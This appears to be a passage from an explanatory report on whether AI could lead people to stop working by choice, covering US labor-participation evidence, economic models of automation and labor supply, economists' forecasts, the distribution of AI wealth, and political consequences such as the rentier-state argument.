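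The American Institute for Boys and Men's *What's really going on with men and work?* cautions that news stories combine several trends that cover different groups and periods: this long decline, the weak position of young men and men without degrees, and the growth of jobs in fields where few men work. In the year before November 2026, for example, health care added an average of 30,000 jobs a month, or 45 percent of all net job growth. A man who used to work in a warehouse could apply for some of those jobs, but many require training, and he may not see them as work for someone like him.

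The decline has been larger among men without college degrees, whose job prospects got worse. If men had left mainly because they were richer, it should have been largest among the wealthiest. Some men without degrees could afford to leave because they had disability payments, a working partner or parents who would take them in, and Levin mentions both the safety net and changing attitudes to living with parents. But this support does not explain why the jobs became less attractive. The American evidence therefore fits the second route out of work, in which the available jobs are not good enough, much better than the first.

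Pinghui Wu, an economist at the Boston Fed, found that men are more likely to leave the labor force when their pay falls relative to that of their peers. The simple model of work and free time does not predict this, because it includes only a person's own wage and unearned income. Suppose a man earns $800 a week and his peers earn $1,000. If their pay rises to $1,250 while his stays the same, he can still buy as much as before, but his pay falls from 80 to 64 percent of theirs. Wu's result implies that he becomes more likely to leave the labor force.

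Pay may matter in this way because it brings status, and it may also affect a man's chances of marrying. Binder and Bound point out that fewer men with little education now form stable families, which could weaken their reasons to earn. If Wu is right, AI could cause withdrawal without making anyone poorer. A technology that doubled some workers' pay and left other workers' pay unchanged would raise average income while giving the second group less reason to keep working.

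Levin and Daniela Vidart argue in *'Nobody Wants to Work Anymore'* (2025) that past disappointments also affect whether men work. They link individual men's work histories to average male wages in the state where each man was born. Prime-age men are more likely to be in the labor force if wages in their home state have been higher over their lifetimes, even when current job markets are the same. The effect persists among men who have moved to another state, and it is stronger for the wages of men of their own race. Nearly all of it comes from wages during childhood, according to Fortune (2026).

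The men who moved are the most useful part of this evidence. Two men in the same city face the same employers today, so if the one who grew up among badly paid men is less likely to work, the cause must be something he brought with him. Levin and Vidart think it is his belief about what work pays, and they also find effects on what men say they expect from the labor market. But a state with falling wages may also have had worse schools or more broken families, which could reduce a man's attachment to work without changing his beliefs about pay. The stronger effect of same-race wages makes some of these explanations less likely, since children of different races in one state share many conditions, but it doesn't rule them out.

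If the explanation is right, displacement and withdrawal become harder to tell apart over time. A factory closes and displaces one generation of men. Their sons conclude that effort isn't rewarded, and some never look for jobs they could have had. Those sons may say in the survey that they don't want a job, and they may mean it. Levin worries that the same could happen now with AI, because young men who read that there will be no jobs may see little point in preparing for one. They could then drop out even if the prediction turns out to be false.

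Binder and Bound doubt that anyone can divide the decline neatly among separate causes, because they think falling demand for workers and other changes reinforced each other among men without a college education. The examples above support this view. Lower pay makes marriage less likely, an unmarried man has less reason to work long hours, and an interrupted career reduces his pay further. It is therefore unwise to ask what percentage of the male decline was voluntary, since the answer depends on where in the chain one starts.

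### Working less without leaving

Participation figures miss people who keep their jobs but work fewer hours. Ivanova (2023), in *The labor shortage is here for one reason—and it's quiet quitting*, describes a study by Dain Lee, Jinhyeok Park and Yongseok Shin that used the same government survey up to 2022. They found that shorter hours accounted for 55 percent of the fall in labor supply since the start of the pandemic, and people leaving the labor force for the rest. Most of the reduction came from highly educated men who had worked 50 hours a week or more. Shin said they were mainly aged 25 to 45, so early retirement was not the cause.

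The participation rate does not change when people work fewer hours but keep their jobs. If a hundred men cut their week from 55 hours to 50, all of them still count as employed, but employers lose 500 hours of work a week, as much as if 12 or 13 people with 40-hour jobs had quit.

These men are a more convincing case of voluntary withdrawal than most of those who left the labor force. They had well-paid jobs, kept them and chose to work fewer hours. They also resemble high-income lottery winners, who cut their earnings more than poorer winners did but were less likely to stop working. Shin suggests that the pandemic made people reconsider how they wanted to live and that remote work let them live that way. He did not test whether they had become richer, so the study shows that prosperous Americans sometimes choose shorter hours but not that wealth was the reason.

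More recent figures on hours don't show a further decline. The average paid week in private companies rose from 34.2 hours in October 2025 to 34.4 in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation — November 2026* (2026). But employers report the hours they pay for, so a salaried manager who stops working at noon on Fridays would probably not affect this average.

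### What a higher reservation wage means

The average reservation wage in the New York Fed's survey rose by 14 percent between March 2025 and March 2026, when it reached a record. This may mean that Americans have become much less willing to work, but some of the increase is a rebound from an unusually low figure in 2025. Even if prices rose over that year by 3.7 percent, the latest annual rate, the real increase was about 10 percent. If offered wages rose by 3 percent, as average pay did in the year to November 2026, reservation wages rose by about 11 percent relative to offers.

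But people can demand higher pay without wanting to work less. Economists who study job search assume that a person without a job compares each offer with the chance of a better one. In a simple version, the reservation wage R satisfies

R = b + k·E[max(w − R, 0)]

Here b is the value of a year without work, including free time and any benefits. The expected value at the end is the average amount by which a random offer w exceeds R, counting offers below R as zero. If we ignore interest, k is the number of offers per year multiplied by the number of years a job lasts. The table assumes two offers a year and jobs that last four years, so k is 8. It also assumes that offers are spread evenly over the range shown.

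| Situation | Value of a year without work (b) | Range of offers | Reservation wage | Share of offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $20,000 | $40,000–80,000 | $60,000 | 50% |
| Better offers | $20,000 | $44,000–88,000 | $65,600 | 51% |
| Better life without work | $45,000 | $40,000–80,000 | $65,600 | 36% |

When all offers improve by 10 percent, this person's reservation wage rises by 9 percent because it is now worth waiting for a better job, but they still accept a slightly larger share of the offers they receive. If life without work improves instead, their reservation wage can rise by the same amount while they turn down many more jobs. Researchers cannot distinguish these situations using a survey that records only the reservation wage. They also need to know what offers people receive and how often they accept them.

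Better offers are unlikely to explain all of the increase in the New York Fed's reservation wage figures, since actual pay rose much more slowly. Changing jobs is also riskier when few employers are hiring, because anyone who loses the new job may struggle to find another. Employed respondents may therefore want a large raise before they would switch. In that case, the higher reservation wage would show that people want to keep their jobs rather than leave work.

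### Is AI already a cause?

So far, AI's clearest effect on American employment is that companies are hiring fewer young people for jobs it can partly do. *'People just do not want the world to change so much'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarizes a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who used payroll records for millions of workers through June. Employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed work. This gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of economy-wide job losses.

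This is displacement, or at least weaker demand for young workers. Refusing offers could explain their lower employment only if far more of them had begun to turn down jobs in exactly the occupations that AI affects. Some may later leave the labor force because they cannot find the work they trained for, as young people in South Korea have done. US figures do not yet show this on a large scale. Between December 2025 and June 2026, participation among people aged 16 to 24 fell by 0.27 percentage points, less than among prime-age workers.

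Data on quitting are also evidence against a wave of voluntary exits. Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, compared each industry's quit rate with its own record over 25 years. In finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, the monthly rate had fallen from 2.5 percent in 2019 to 1.8 percent, its lowest since 2013. In the rest of the private sector it was close to normal. If AI had made white-collar workers rich enough to leave, or made their jobs so bad that they walked out, quits should have risen in those industries. Levanon thinks people are staying because there are few other jobs to go to. However, most people who quit move to another employer, so a fall in job changes could hide a small increase in the number who leave work altogether.

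People who still have jobs may be working longer because of AI. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) studied one-day time diaries from about 124,000 Americans between 2004 and 2023, excluding the technology sector. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing descriptions of its tasks with AI patents. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people in exposed occupations began to work more and had less leisure. Being three-quarters rather than one-quarter of the way up the exposure ranking was associated with an increase of 3.75 hours of work a week. Over the whole period, a similar difference in exposure to AI in general was associated with 2.25 extra hours, or about half that when the researchers compared people within the same occupation.

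Jiang and colleagues give several reasons for the longer days. AI can make an hour of work more productive, and so more worthwhile. Hours and wages were both higher in more exposed jobs, as this explanation predicts. AI also makes it easier for employers to monitor staff. When the pandemic sent people home, hours rose more in remote-capable jobs exposed to monitoring software. The increase was also larger where a few employers dominated hiring or companies faced strong competition, because workers there kept little of the gain. In the simple model, their wage per hour of effort rose or their boss demanded more, but they did not become rich enough for the income effect to shorten their week.

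There are reasons to be cautious about the ChatGPT result. The data cover only about a year after its release, and 3.75 hours is more than a tenth of an average working week, a very large effect for a tool that many people had barely begun to use. The occupations most exposed to it are also mostly office jobs, in which educated workers had cut their hours during the pandemic. If some of these workers returned to their old schedules in 2023, the increase in their hours would look like an effect of AI. However, the increase was larger in jobs that AI complements and in regions where people searched for AI more often on Google, and Shin thought the shorter hours were lasting into 2023.

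The diaries also contain little information about people who stop working altogether. The sample includes unemployed people only if the survey lists a recent occupation for them, so most people who left work long ago are missing. A technology could lengthen the workday for people who keep their jobs while others give theirs up, and this study would record only the longer days. Its evidence on hours is therefore compatible with the evidence on hiring. Companies may be getting more work from experienced employees, who now use AI to do work they once gave to beginners, although Jiang and colleagues found no sign that staff cuts caused longer days before 2024.

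Neither study covers a period in which most workers received much income from AI without working for it. A few thousand employees of AI companies have become rich enough to retire, but even if 10,000 retired, the US labor force participation rate would fall by less than 0.004 percentage points.

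## Do economic models of AI leave out the choice not to work?

AI has not yet given most workers an income they could live on without a job, so forecasts of how many would stop working have to come from models. The best-known economic models of AI leave out the choice not to work, though in different ways. A few economists have made it central to their research.

### Models with a fixed number of workers

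Most economists who model automation treat production as a set of tasks, each of which employers give to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. When AI improves, machines take over some tasks and workers crowd into the rest, which lowers wages. Cheaper production also raises demand for the tasks people still do, which raises wages. If a model fixes the number of people who want to work, wages adjust until all of them have jobs, so AI can make workers richer or poorer but can't change how many people work.

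Barkan (2024) writes in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* that nearly all earlier studies of automation assume a fixed labor supply, and knows of only one exception, a 2017 paper by Prettner and Strulik. Barkan's recent examples of this work, which tracks growth, wages and inequality, include 2024 papers by Daron Acemoglu and by Korinek and Suh. Wang and Wong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, report Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, by at most 0.66 percent, or about 0.064 percent a year. They add that AI has little effect on total employment in task models where workers can move freely between tasks. This is not evidence that people would keep working if they became rich, because these models assume that the number of workers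 stays the same.

In Barkan's own model, households do choose their hours, and they refuse to work below a certain wage. A single company employs everyone, and it replaces its whole workforce once machines become productive enough. Its profit rises, but the households own no shares and receive none of it, so AI can never make them rich enough to quit.

### Models in which employers decide who works

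Other economists let employment fall but leave the decision to employers. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, describes a "displacement spiral". Companies replace workers with AI, the lost wages reduce consumer spending, profit margins shrink, and companies respond by automating more. Chen tracks labor's share of national income, which changes according to

change in labor share = −(work moved to AI) − β·(pressure on profits) + (new tasks for people)

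where β sets how strongly companies react to weak sales. Depending on how fast AI improves and how quickly new tasks appear, the share can hold steady, settle at a lower level or collapse. Chen lists three ways it can fall: layoffs, lower wages and hiring freezes. All three are things employers do.

Adding voluntary withdrawal to the model could slow this spiral or speed it up. A worker who retires on dividends keeps spending and may leave a vacancy for someone displaced by AI. Chen notes that companies have to share productivity gains with their staff when workers are scarce, and voluntary exits would make workers scarcer. But in the same model a company automates a task whenever AI costs less than a person, so higher wages would also lead companies to automate more tasks.

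*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that competition leads companies to automate more than is good for them as a group. A company that replaces a worker saves the whole wage but bears only part of the resulting loss of sales, because the worker used to buy from its rivals too. The argument depends on workers losing their income along with their jobs, so it would not apply to people who left because they had another income.

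In Wang and Wong's model of how people find and lose jobs, everyone either has a job or is looking for one, and AI improves by learning from people at work. With figures chosen to match US data, output per worker more than triples and employment falls by 23 percent, with half of that fall coming within five years. AI also makes unemployment more pleasant, since its value, including free time, rises in line with output per worker. But Wang and Wong assume that an extra dollar is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. This removes the income effect, and nobody in the model gives up looking for work.

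*Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives people without jobs more choices. They can choose which jobs to apply for, weighing higher pay against a lower chance of being hired, and they can retrain in skills that AI cannot copy. AI needs data that workers produce, which helps keep workers valuable. The model's unemployment rate starts at 4.5 percent and rises to 6.3 percent if the share of skills exposed to AI grows ninefold. Unemployment reaches 14.8 percent if AI also becomes a perfect substitute for the remaining skills.

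Wages rise by 93 percent in that last case, yet everyone without a job still looks for one. The model's workers have no savings and spend whatever they earn. Wages start at about 49 percent of output, and workers receive none of the rest. Chequer and colleagues mention a version with savings, which would be better suited to studying withdrawal from work.

### Changing occupation or leaving work

Some models let workers choose their occupation but not whether to work. *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change* (Carpena and Galle, 2026) models labor demand and supply together. Each person is better at some occupations than others and takes the one that pays them most. In the baseline model, people cannot choose to stay at home, so the shares of people in each occupation always add up to 100 percent. Carpena and Galle track wages in each occupation.

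In a simplified version, when AI makes one occupation's output cheaper relative to others, its relative wage changes by

(θ − ψ)/(θ + κ − 1)

percent for each 1 percent change in relative cost. Here θ measures how easily machines replace workers in the occupation, ψ how much its sales grow when its output gets cheaper, and κ how readily workers move to other occupations. Take θ = 3, the top of the range that Carpena and Galle consider plausible, and their value of 1.34 for ψ. They estimate κ at 2.9 for older workers and 4.7 for younger ones. If relative costs fall by 10 percent, relative wages fall by about 3.5 percent in a workforce that moves as little as older workers do, and by 2.6 percent in one as mobile as the young. People who can leave an occupation easily lose less, and their departure protects those who stay.

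Leaving work altogether would protect the remaining workers in the same way, but across the whole economy instead of one occupation. Carpena and Galle also report an extended model with unemployment and variable hours, in which AI raises real income by 8.7 percent. About half of that gain comes from people working more, with 20 percent from longer hours and 30 percent from a higher employment rate. One would expect this if better pay attracts people to work and few of them have much unearned income.

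Labor supply also varies in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of developing economies. In one of its scenarios, cheaper AI raises wages sharply and households respond by sending more people to work. Economists therefore don't always hold labor supply fixed, but they usually leave out income from AI that people receive whether or not they work. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* is an exception, because the preferences in its model include an income effect.

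| Model | What workers can choose | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Task models (Acemoglu; Korinek and Suh) | Nothing; the number of workers is fixed | Productivity, growth, wages, inequality |
| Barkan | Hours, but they own no capital | Output, employment, wages, profit |
| Chen | Nothing; employers set employment | Labor's share of income, consumer demand |
| Wang and Wong | How to bargain over pay | Unemployment, productivity |
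| Chequer and colleagues | Which jobs to seek, whether to retrain | Unemployment, wages |
| Carpena and Galle, baseline | Occupation | Wages by occupation |
| Korinek and Juelfs | Whether to work, and how much | Who works, welfare |

### Who would stop first?

Some standard models rule out withdrawal by assuming that the first moment of work is no burden, so people always work a little, even for almost no pay. Korinek and Juelfs criticize this assumption, and in their own model, as in the simple model of hours, people can stop working entirely.

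They then ask how a planner who cared equally about everyone would share out work and income as machines improved. The planner gives everyone the same consumption, c, whatever they produce. With the logarithmic preferences of the simple model of hours, a person who could produce w by working all the time should work

h = 1 − b·c/w

or not at all if w is below b·c. Suppose there are three people with productivities of 80, 100 and 120, b is 1.5, and machines add to output without changing what people can produce.

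| Total machine output | Consumption per person | Hours, productivity 80 | Hours, productivity 100 | Hours, productivity 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 48 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 53 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 180 | 67 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 240 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The least productive person stops working first. They value free time as much as anyone else does, but society gives up less output when they take it. Korinek and Juelfs call this a comparative advantage in enjoying leisure, and contrast it with welfare systems that push people with low productivity into jobs. Under the planner, the least productive person is the best off because they have the same consumption as the others and more free time.

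A market would not necessarily produce this order. A person who keeps their own wage stops working when their unearned income reaches w/b. If the three people shared the machines' output equally, the least productive would still stop first, but only when that output reached 160 instead of 100. If the most productive person owned all the machines, that person would stop once output reached 80, and the other two would keep working as before. Korinek and Juelfs show who ought to stop first, but their result predicts who would stop first only if income from AI is spread widely.

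Korinek and Juelfs also allow for people who enjoy their jobs. The planner then has people with low productivity and dull jobs stop working first. Some people should never stop, because the meaning they get from work outweighs the lost free time even if they produce nothing. Korinek and Juelfs suspect that most workers would give up their jobs for less than their current pay, citing Gallup's finding that about 65 percent of American employees are not engaged at work. This inference is loose, since a bored employee may still value the routine or the company of coworkers.

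### What economists forecast

The *Wall Street Journal* asked 16 economists, including Chandar, about AI. All who answered expected it to raise productivity. Five predicted a net loss of jobs, eight predicted no change and two predicted net growth, which accounts for 15 of the 16. Those who predicted a loss were Chandar, Daron Acemoglu, Rebecca Henderson, Pascual Restrepo and Justin Wolfers.

Chandar took the question to be about the participation rate of people of prime working age over some 50 years, with everything except AI held constant, but others may have had unemployment or the next decade in mind. The same five also said that AI would replace workers rather than complement them and would reduce demand for white-collar work, which suggests that displacement was behind at least some of their answers. Chandar also expects many of today's jobs to disappear, but attributes the fall in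 participation mainly to greater wealth. A count of how many economists predict "job loss" therefore doesn't separate displacement from the effect of greater wealth.

Chandar names three ways the forecast could fail. AI might not make the economy rich enough, because a few tasks that only people can do limit growth in the rest of the economy. People might like working for its own sake. Or the things money buys might become so good that people keep wanting more money. The last two are claims about what people want, so a model with fixed labor supply can't be used to judge them.

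In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected a labor force participation rate of 58 percent in 2050, down from 62.6 percent in 2025. The Congressional Budget Office projects 62.2 percent. The economists also forecast participation in 2050 under different speeds of AI progress up to 2030, which HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* lists as 59.2 percent for slow progress, 57 percent for moderate and 55 percent for rapid. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. Their 80 percent range for participation in that scenario ran from 45.5 to 61 percent.

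They expected AI to account for about half of the fall to 55 percent, equivalent to some 10 million jobs. They did not have to say whether those people would be unable to find work or would no longer need it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, reports the reasons economists gave for their growth forecasts. Many expected companies to adopt AI slowly, shortages of energy and chips to limit its spread, and an aging population to offset some of the gains. A few wrote that rapid progress could cause large numbers of people to leave the workforce, or even create a "post-work economy", and that this would hold back growth. They may have had either displacement or withdrawal in mind.

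Economists in the survey also expected a universal basic income to lower participation by 2 percentage points, more than any other policy in the survey, so they believe that unearned income reduces work. They expected the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050 if progress is rapid. If most people own little, they cannot retire on AI shares, so without large transfers the fall in participation would have to come mostly from displacement. But these forecasts are medians from separate questions, so together they may not represent any one economist's view.

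### What wages reveal

Displacement and withdrawal both lower employment, but displacement pushes wages down and withdrawal pushes them up. A small model shows how the two combine. Let L be employment and w the wage, both measured relative to what they would have been without AI. Employers' demand for workers is

ln L = D − η·ln w

where D is negative if AI reduces the need for workers, and η is the percentage by which employers cut jobs when the wage rises by 1 percent. The supply of workers is

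ln L = ε·ln w − m

where ε is the percentage by which the supply of labor grows when the wage rises by 1 percent, and m is withdrawal. Setting the two equal gives

ln w = (D + m)/(η + ε)

ln L = (ε·D − η·m)/(η + ε)

The table uses η = 1 and, except in the first row, ε = 0.25. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from data.

| Case | D | m | Wage | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement, fixed labor supply (ε = 0) | −0.10 | 0 | −9.5% | 0 |
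| Displacement alone | −0.10 | 0 | −7.7% | −2.0% |
| Withdrawal alone | 0 | 0.05 | +4.1% | −3.9% |
| Displacement and withdrawal | −0.10 | 0.05 | −3.9% | −5.8% |
| Higher demand and withdrawal | +0.10 | 0.05 | +12.7% | −2.0% |

Displacement alone cuts wages by about 8 percent and employment by about 2 percent. Adding withdrawal halves the fall in wages, to about 4 percent, and triples the fall in employment, to about 6 percent. An economist who saw that 6 percent fall and ignored withdrawal would infer that demand had dropped three times as much as it had, and would expect wages to be down by 21 percent. In the last row, which is close to Chandar's forecast, employment falls by as much as under displacement alone, but workers are in demand and their pay is up by 13 percent.

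Rearranging the supply equation gives m = ε·ln w − ln L, so a researcher who knew ε could use wages and employment to estimate withdrawal. The estimate is sensitive to ε. In the fourth row, the correct ε of 0.25 gives m = 0.05, but an ε of 1 would give only 0.02, and an ε of 1.5 would give zero, wrongly implying that nobody had withdrawn.

Average wages can also rise for reasons unrelated to scarcity. Suppose five people earn $20 an hour and five earn $40. If employers dismiss two of the lower-paid workers, the average rises from $30 to $32.50, although nobody got a raise. Karger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Davis, which found that employment had lagged in the industries most exposed to AI while wages there had not fallen. That pattern could come from workers withdrawing or from companies no longer hiring beginners. To avoid mistaking a change in who is employed for a raise, researchers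 should follow the same people's pay over time.

Rising wages and falling employment are not enough to prove that people are choosing not to work. In the most extreme case modelled by Chequer and colleagues, unemployment is 14.8 percent and wages are 93 percent higher, but nobody has withdrawn from work. AI makes the people who keep their jobs much more productive, while others struggle to find one. It would also help to know whether people without jobs are looking for work and whether employers have vacancies they cannot fill.

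The test is least useful where AI is most capable. Korinek and Juelfs point out that the cost of having a machine do a job sets a ceiling on what people can earn by doing it. Near that ceiling, a small rise in wages leads employers to replace many workers, so η is large. With η = 10, the same withdrawal of 0.05 would raise wages by only 0.5 percent, which a researcher could easily miss, while employment fell by almost 5 percent.

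### Who would receive the wealth?

Leaving withdrawal out of a model matters little if few people get any income from AI. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the most optimistic forecast of who would get it. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate labor, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They expect full automation to drive wages down, possibly below what a person needs to survive, while making most people much richer. Many families already own a pension fund or a house, and even a small amount of capital would be enough to live on if its value grew with the economy. Governments in rich countries have also increased spending on people who do not work, from less than 10 percent of national income a century ago to between 15 and 35 percent now.

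Barnett and colleagues compare this future with Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on at least $5,700 a month. They also compare it with the end of child labor, when families that no longer needed their children's wages stopped sending them to work. This is a good example of people using wealth to withdraw from work, though laws against child labor and free schools also played a part. They concede that anyone who owned almost nothing before automation could be left destitute, but think this unlikely in rich democracies.

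Their estimate that US taxes could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year assumes that the economy grows tenfold. Paying $150,000 to each of about 276 million adults would cost $41 trillion a year. The economists in the survey expected GDP of only $54.7 trillion in 2050, even with rapid AI progress, so the payments would take three-quarters of it. Paying $12,000 a year, as in the Texas and Illinois trial, would cost $3.3 trillion, or 6 percent of GDP.

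How the gains are divided matters as much as their size. The economists' 2050 forecast with rapid progress is $11 trillion higher than their general forecast. Shared equally, that would give each adult about $40,000 a year, enough for many people to consider leaving work. If it all went instead to owners of wealth in proportion to their holdings, and the richest tenth held 80 percent, people in that tenth would receive about $320,000 each. Everyone else would receive about $9,000 on average, less than the trial paid, and the many people who own almost nothing would get far less. A model without withdrawal could be badly wrong about employment if the gains were shared equally, but it would be wrong mainly about the rich if they were divided by wealth.

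Chandar expects more people to buy shares as the rewards of owning capital grow. A commenter on Chandar's post objected that share prices rise as soon as investors expect those rewards, so the gains go to people who already own shares. The commenter concluded that the government would have to own some of the capital. The objection is right if investors foresee AI's profits accurately. If investors underestimate those profits, people who buy later can still do well, but a worker with no savings cannot buy many shares either way.

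Transfers could reach those workers, and Korinek and Juelfs argue that governments should not require recipients to have a job. They expect such payments to help even people who keep working, because employers have to offer them better pay and conditions when others leave. In the small model, m produces this rise in wages. Economists who hold labor supply fixed miss both this benefit of a basic income and the loss of output it causes.

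### Is human work still needed?

If machines could do everything more cheaply than people, withdrawal from work would hardly affect output. Economists could forecast growth without accounting for it, though it would matter a great deal to the people concerned. The omission is more serious if AI makes the country rich while some essential work still needs people. For example, if a tenth of nurses retired on their AI dividends and no machine could replace them, patients would wait longer or hospitals would pay much more.

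Some such jobs might survive because customers prefer a person even when a machine could do the work. Korinek and Juelfs call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. For enough of them to last, people would have to be able to tell a human from a machine, still prefer the human, and be able to afford one. Widely shared AI wealth would help people pay, but it would also make them less willing to take the jobs.

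Withdrawal could also slow AI itself. In Wang and Wong's model, AI learns from people at work, and its capability grows at the rate

μ·H − δ

where H is the number of people employed, μ is how fast AI learns from each of them, and δ is how fast its performance decays. Capability stays constant only when H equals δ/μ. If 5 percent of the labor force left for good, employment would at first be too low to keep AI at its current level. AI would then get worse and replace fewer people until employment had climbed back to δ/μ. In the long run, withdrawal would leave the country with as many workers as before and less capable AI, provided enough people were still willing to work. This follows from assuming that AI depends on a steady supply of new human data, which may not hold.

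### The case for holding labor supply fixed

A fixed labor supply can be a reasonable simplification over a few years. Chandar argues that most families still need a wage, so when demand for labor changes, pay and hours are likely to adjust more than the number of people who work. The assumption also lets economists isolate AI's effect on the demand for labor, which is hard to estimate even on its own.

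Leaving out the choice not to work is particularly reasonable in Acemoglu's estimate, because no plausible model of labor supply would change his conclusion much. He expects AI to raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over about ten years. If income rose by the same percentage, someone earning $60,000 would gain about $400 a year. Even if all of that were unearned income, and the person responded as strongly as American lottery winners do, they would give up only about $200 of pay, or a third of 1 percent.

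This defense depends on the gains being small, because people respond quickly to money. Swedish lottery winners cut their earnings almost at once. Chequer and colleagues find that wages could nearly double in 20 years. If hours fell as they have in the past, by about 0.15 percent for each 1 percent rise in productivity, that alone would shorten working time by around 9 percent. Karger and colleagues also cite a 2024 model by Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year once AI can do most human work. Income would then double about every four years, and if even a modest share of it reached ordinary households, a fixed labor supply would be a poor assumption within a decade.

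## What would widespread withdrawal do to politics?

No democracy has yet had a large share of its working-age people leave work by choice, so predictions about the politics rest on smaller or different events, such as cash trials, lottery wins, oil booms and factory closures. These are fairly good evidence of how extra money affects a person's political views, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if millions of people stopped depending on wages at the same time.

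### Bargaining with a way out

People who can afford to quit can ask more of their employers. The philosophers Philippe Van Parijs and Karl Widerquist make this central to their case for an unconditional income. Widerquist describes freedom as "the power to say no", and Van Parijs expects a basic income to strengthen people's bargaining position by "multiplying exit options". Howard and Mathur (2025), in *Basic Income, Labour Power, and the Exit Option*, distinguish three ways to use this power: leaving a job, working less, and staying but demanding better terms.

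How much an income helps depends on how unpleasant the job is. Let f be the share of her total income that a worker would give up to be free of the job. With the logarithmic utility used earlier and an unconditional income of y, the lowest pay she would accept is

y·f/(1 − f)

Suppose her employer would pay up to $40,000, and they settle halfway between that and the lowest pay she would accept. With no other income she would accept any pay, so she earns $20,000. If she receives $12,000 a year unconditionally and f is 0.2, her lowest acceptable pay is $3,000, and her pay rises to $21,500. If the job is so bad that f is 0.5, she refuses anything below $12,000, and her pay rises to $26,000. This fits Van Parijs's view that a basic income would do most for people in the worst jobs.

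Howard and Mathur report on two pilots that combined cash with community organizers. In Hyderabad, India, about 1,400 people in poor settlements, many of them garbage collectors, received 1,000 rupees a month per adult and 500 per child for 18 months. In Dhaka, Bangladesh, more than 1,500 households received around 3,000 taka a month. The payments equaled a fifth to a quarter of household income.

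Hardly anyone left work. In Hyderabad, 52 percent of respondents had paid work both before and after the payments, and 95 percent stayed in the same employment. But many people worked less. The share of households working seven days a week fell from 55 percent to about 39 percent halfway through, then rose to 46 percent by the end. One couple hired a helper for their garbage round so that each could take a day off every week.

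Some people also asked for better treatment. Domestic workers negotiated over pay, and young men working at function halls began refusing late shifts. In November 2023, hundreds of garbage collectors formed a collective, which asked the city for identity cards, insurance and a fixed monthly fee of 250 rupees from each household they served. This is the pilots' most striking result, but also the hardest to credit to the cash, because neither pilot had a control group and the organizers helped set up the collective. When the researchers asked what the cash had done for them, people mostly named health, education and food. Howard and Mathur think the organizing was necessary and that the cash helped by making people trust the organizers. The pilots are reasonable evidence that modest payments let poor people take time off, but weak evidence that payments alone give workers power.

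Howard and Mathur also raise a theoretical objection, taken from Simon Birnbaum and Jurgen De Wispelaere. A threat to quit gives a worker little bargaining power if other people are waiting for the job or a machine can do it. Employers might then improve conditions for staff they cannot replace and worsen them for everyone else. In the example above, suppose a machine could do the unpleasant job for $22,000. The employer will not pay more than that, so the worker with $12,000 of her own settles for $17,000, less than she earned before she had the income. Her total income is still higher, but only because of the $12,000.

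Mass withdrawal would partly answer this objection, because fewer people would be waiting for each job, but a pilot in a few settlements cannot test that effect.

### Governments that no longer need workers

Workers also have power over governments, because they can strike and because governments need their taxes. The theory of the "rentier state" concerns countries where this power is weak. Hossein Mahdavy set it out in a 1970 study of Iran, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed it in the 1980s. A government that lives on oil revenue doesn't have to tax its citizens, so it has less need to bargain with them, and it can buy their consent with jobs and services.

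In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross tested the theory with data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he controlled for income and other differences. He suggested three reasons. Oil lets governments keep taxes low and spend generously, it pays for police and armies, and it lets a country grow rich without moving people into the industrial and service jobs in which they gain skills and organize. The third reason applies most closely to a society in which people have stopped working.

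Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in 2011 that such comparisons mistake the cause. They followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their oil income grew. Many oil states may have been authoritarian for older reasons. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits away from foreign companies. Thad Dunning has argued that oil can even protect democracy, since rich people have less to fear from voters when the state can spend without taxing them. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. On balance, the evidence suggests that oil money helps unaccountable rulers stay in power, but there is much weaker evidence that it destroys established democracies.

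Some writers on AI apply the same reasoning to capital. They argue that since the Industrial Revolution, states have competed by educating their people and giving them considerable freedom, because skilled and prosperous citizens made the state stronger. If machines did nearly all the work, including that of soldiers, governments would lose this reason to look after people, and strikes would have no force. Governments might still pay everyone an income, but only out of goodwill or because voters insisted.

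This is conjecture, and it probably underrates voting. Pensioners in rich democracies have mostly stopped working, yet politicians are reluctant to cut their benefits because pensioners vote in large numbers. However, pensioners can say they paid for their benefits through decades of work, while a generation that had never worked would need another justification.

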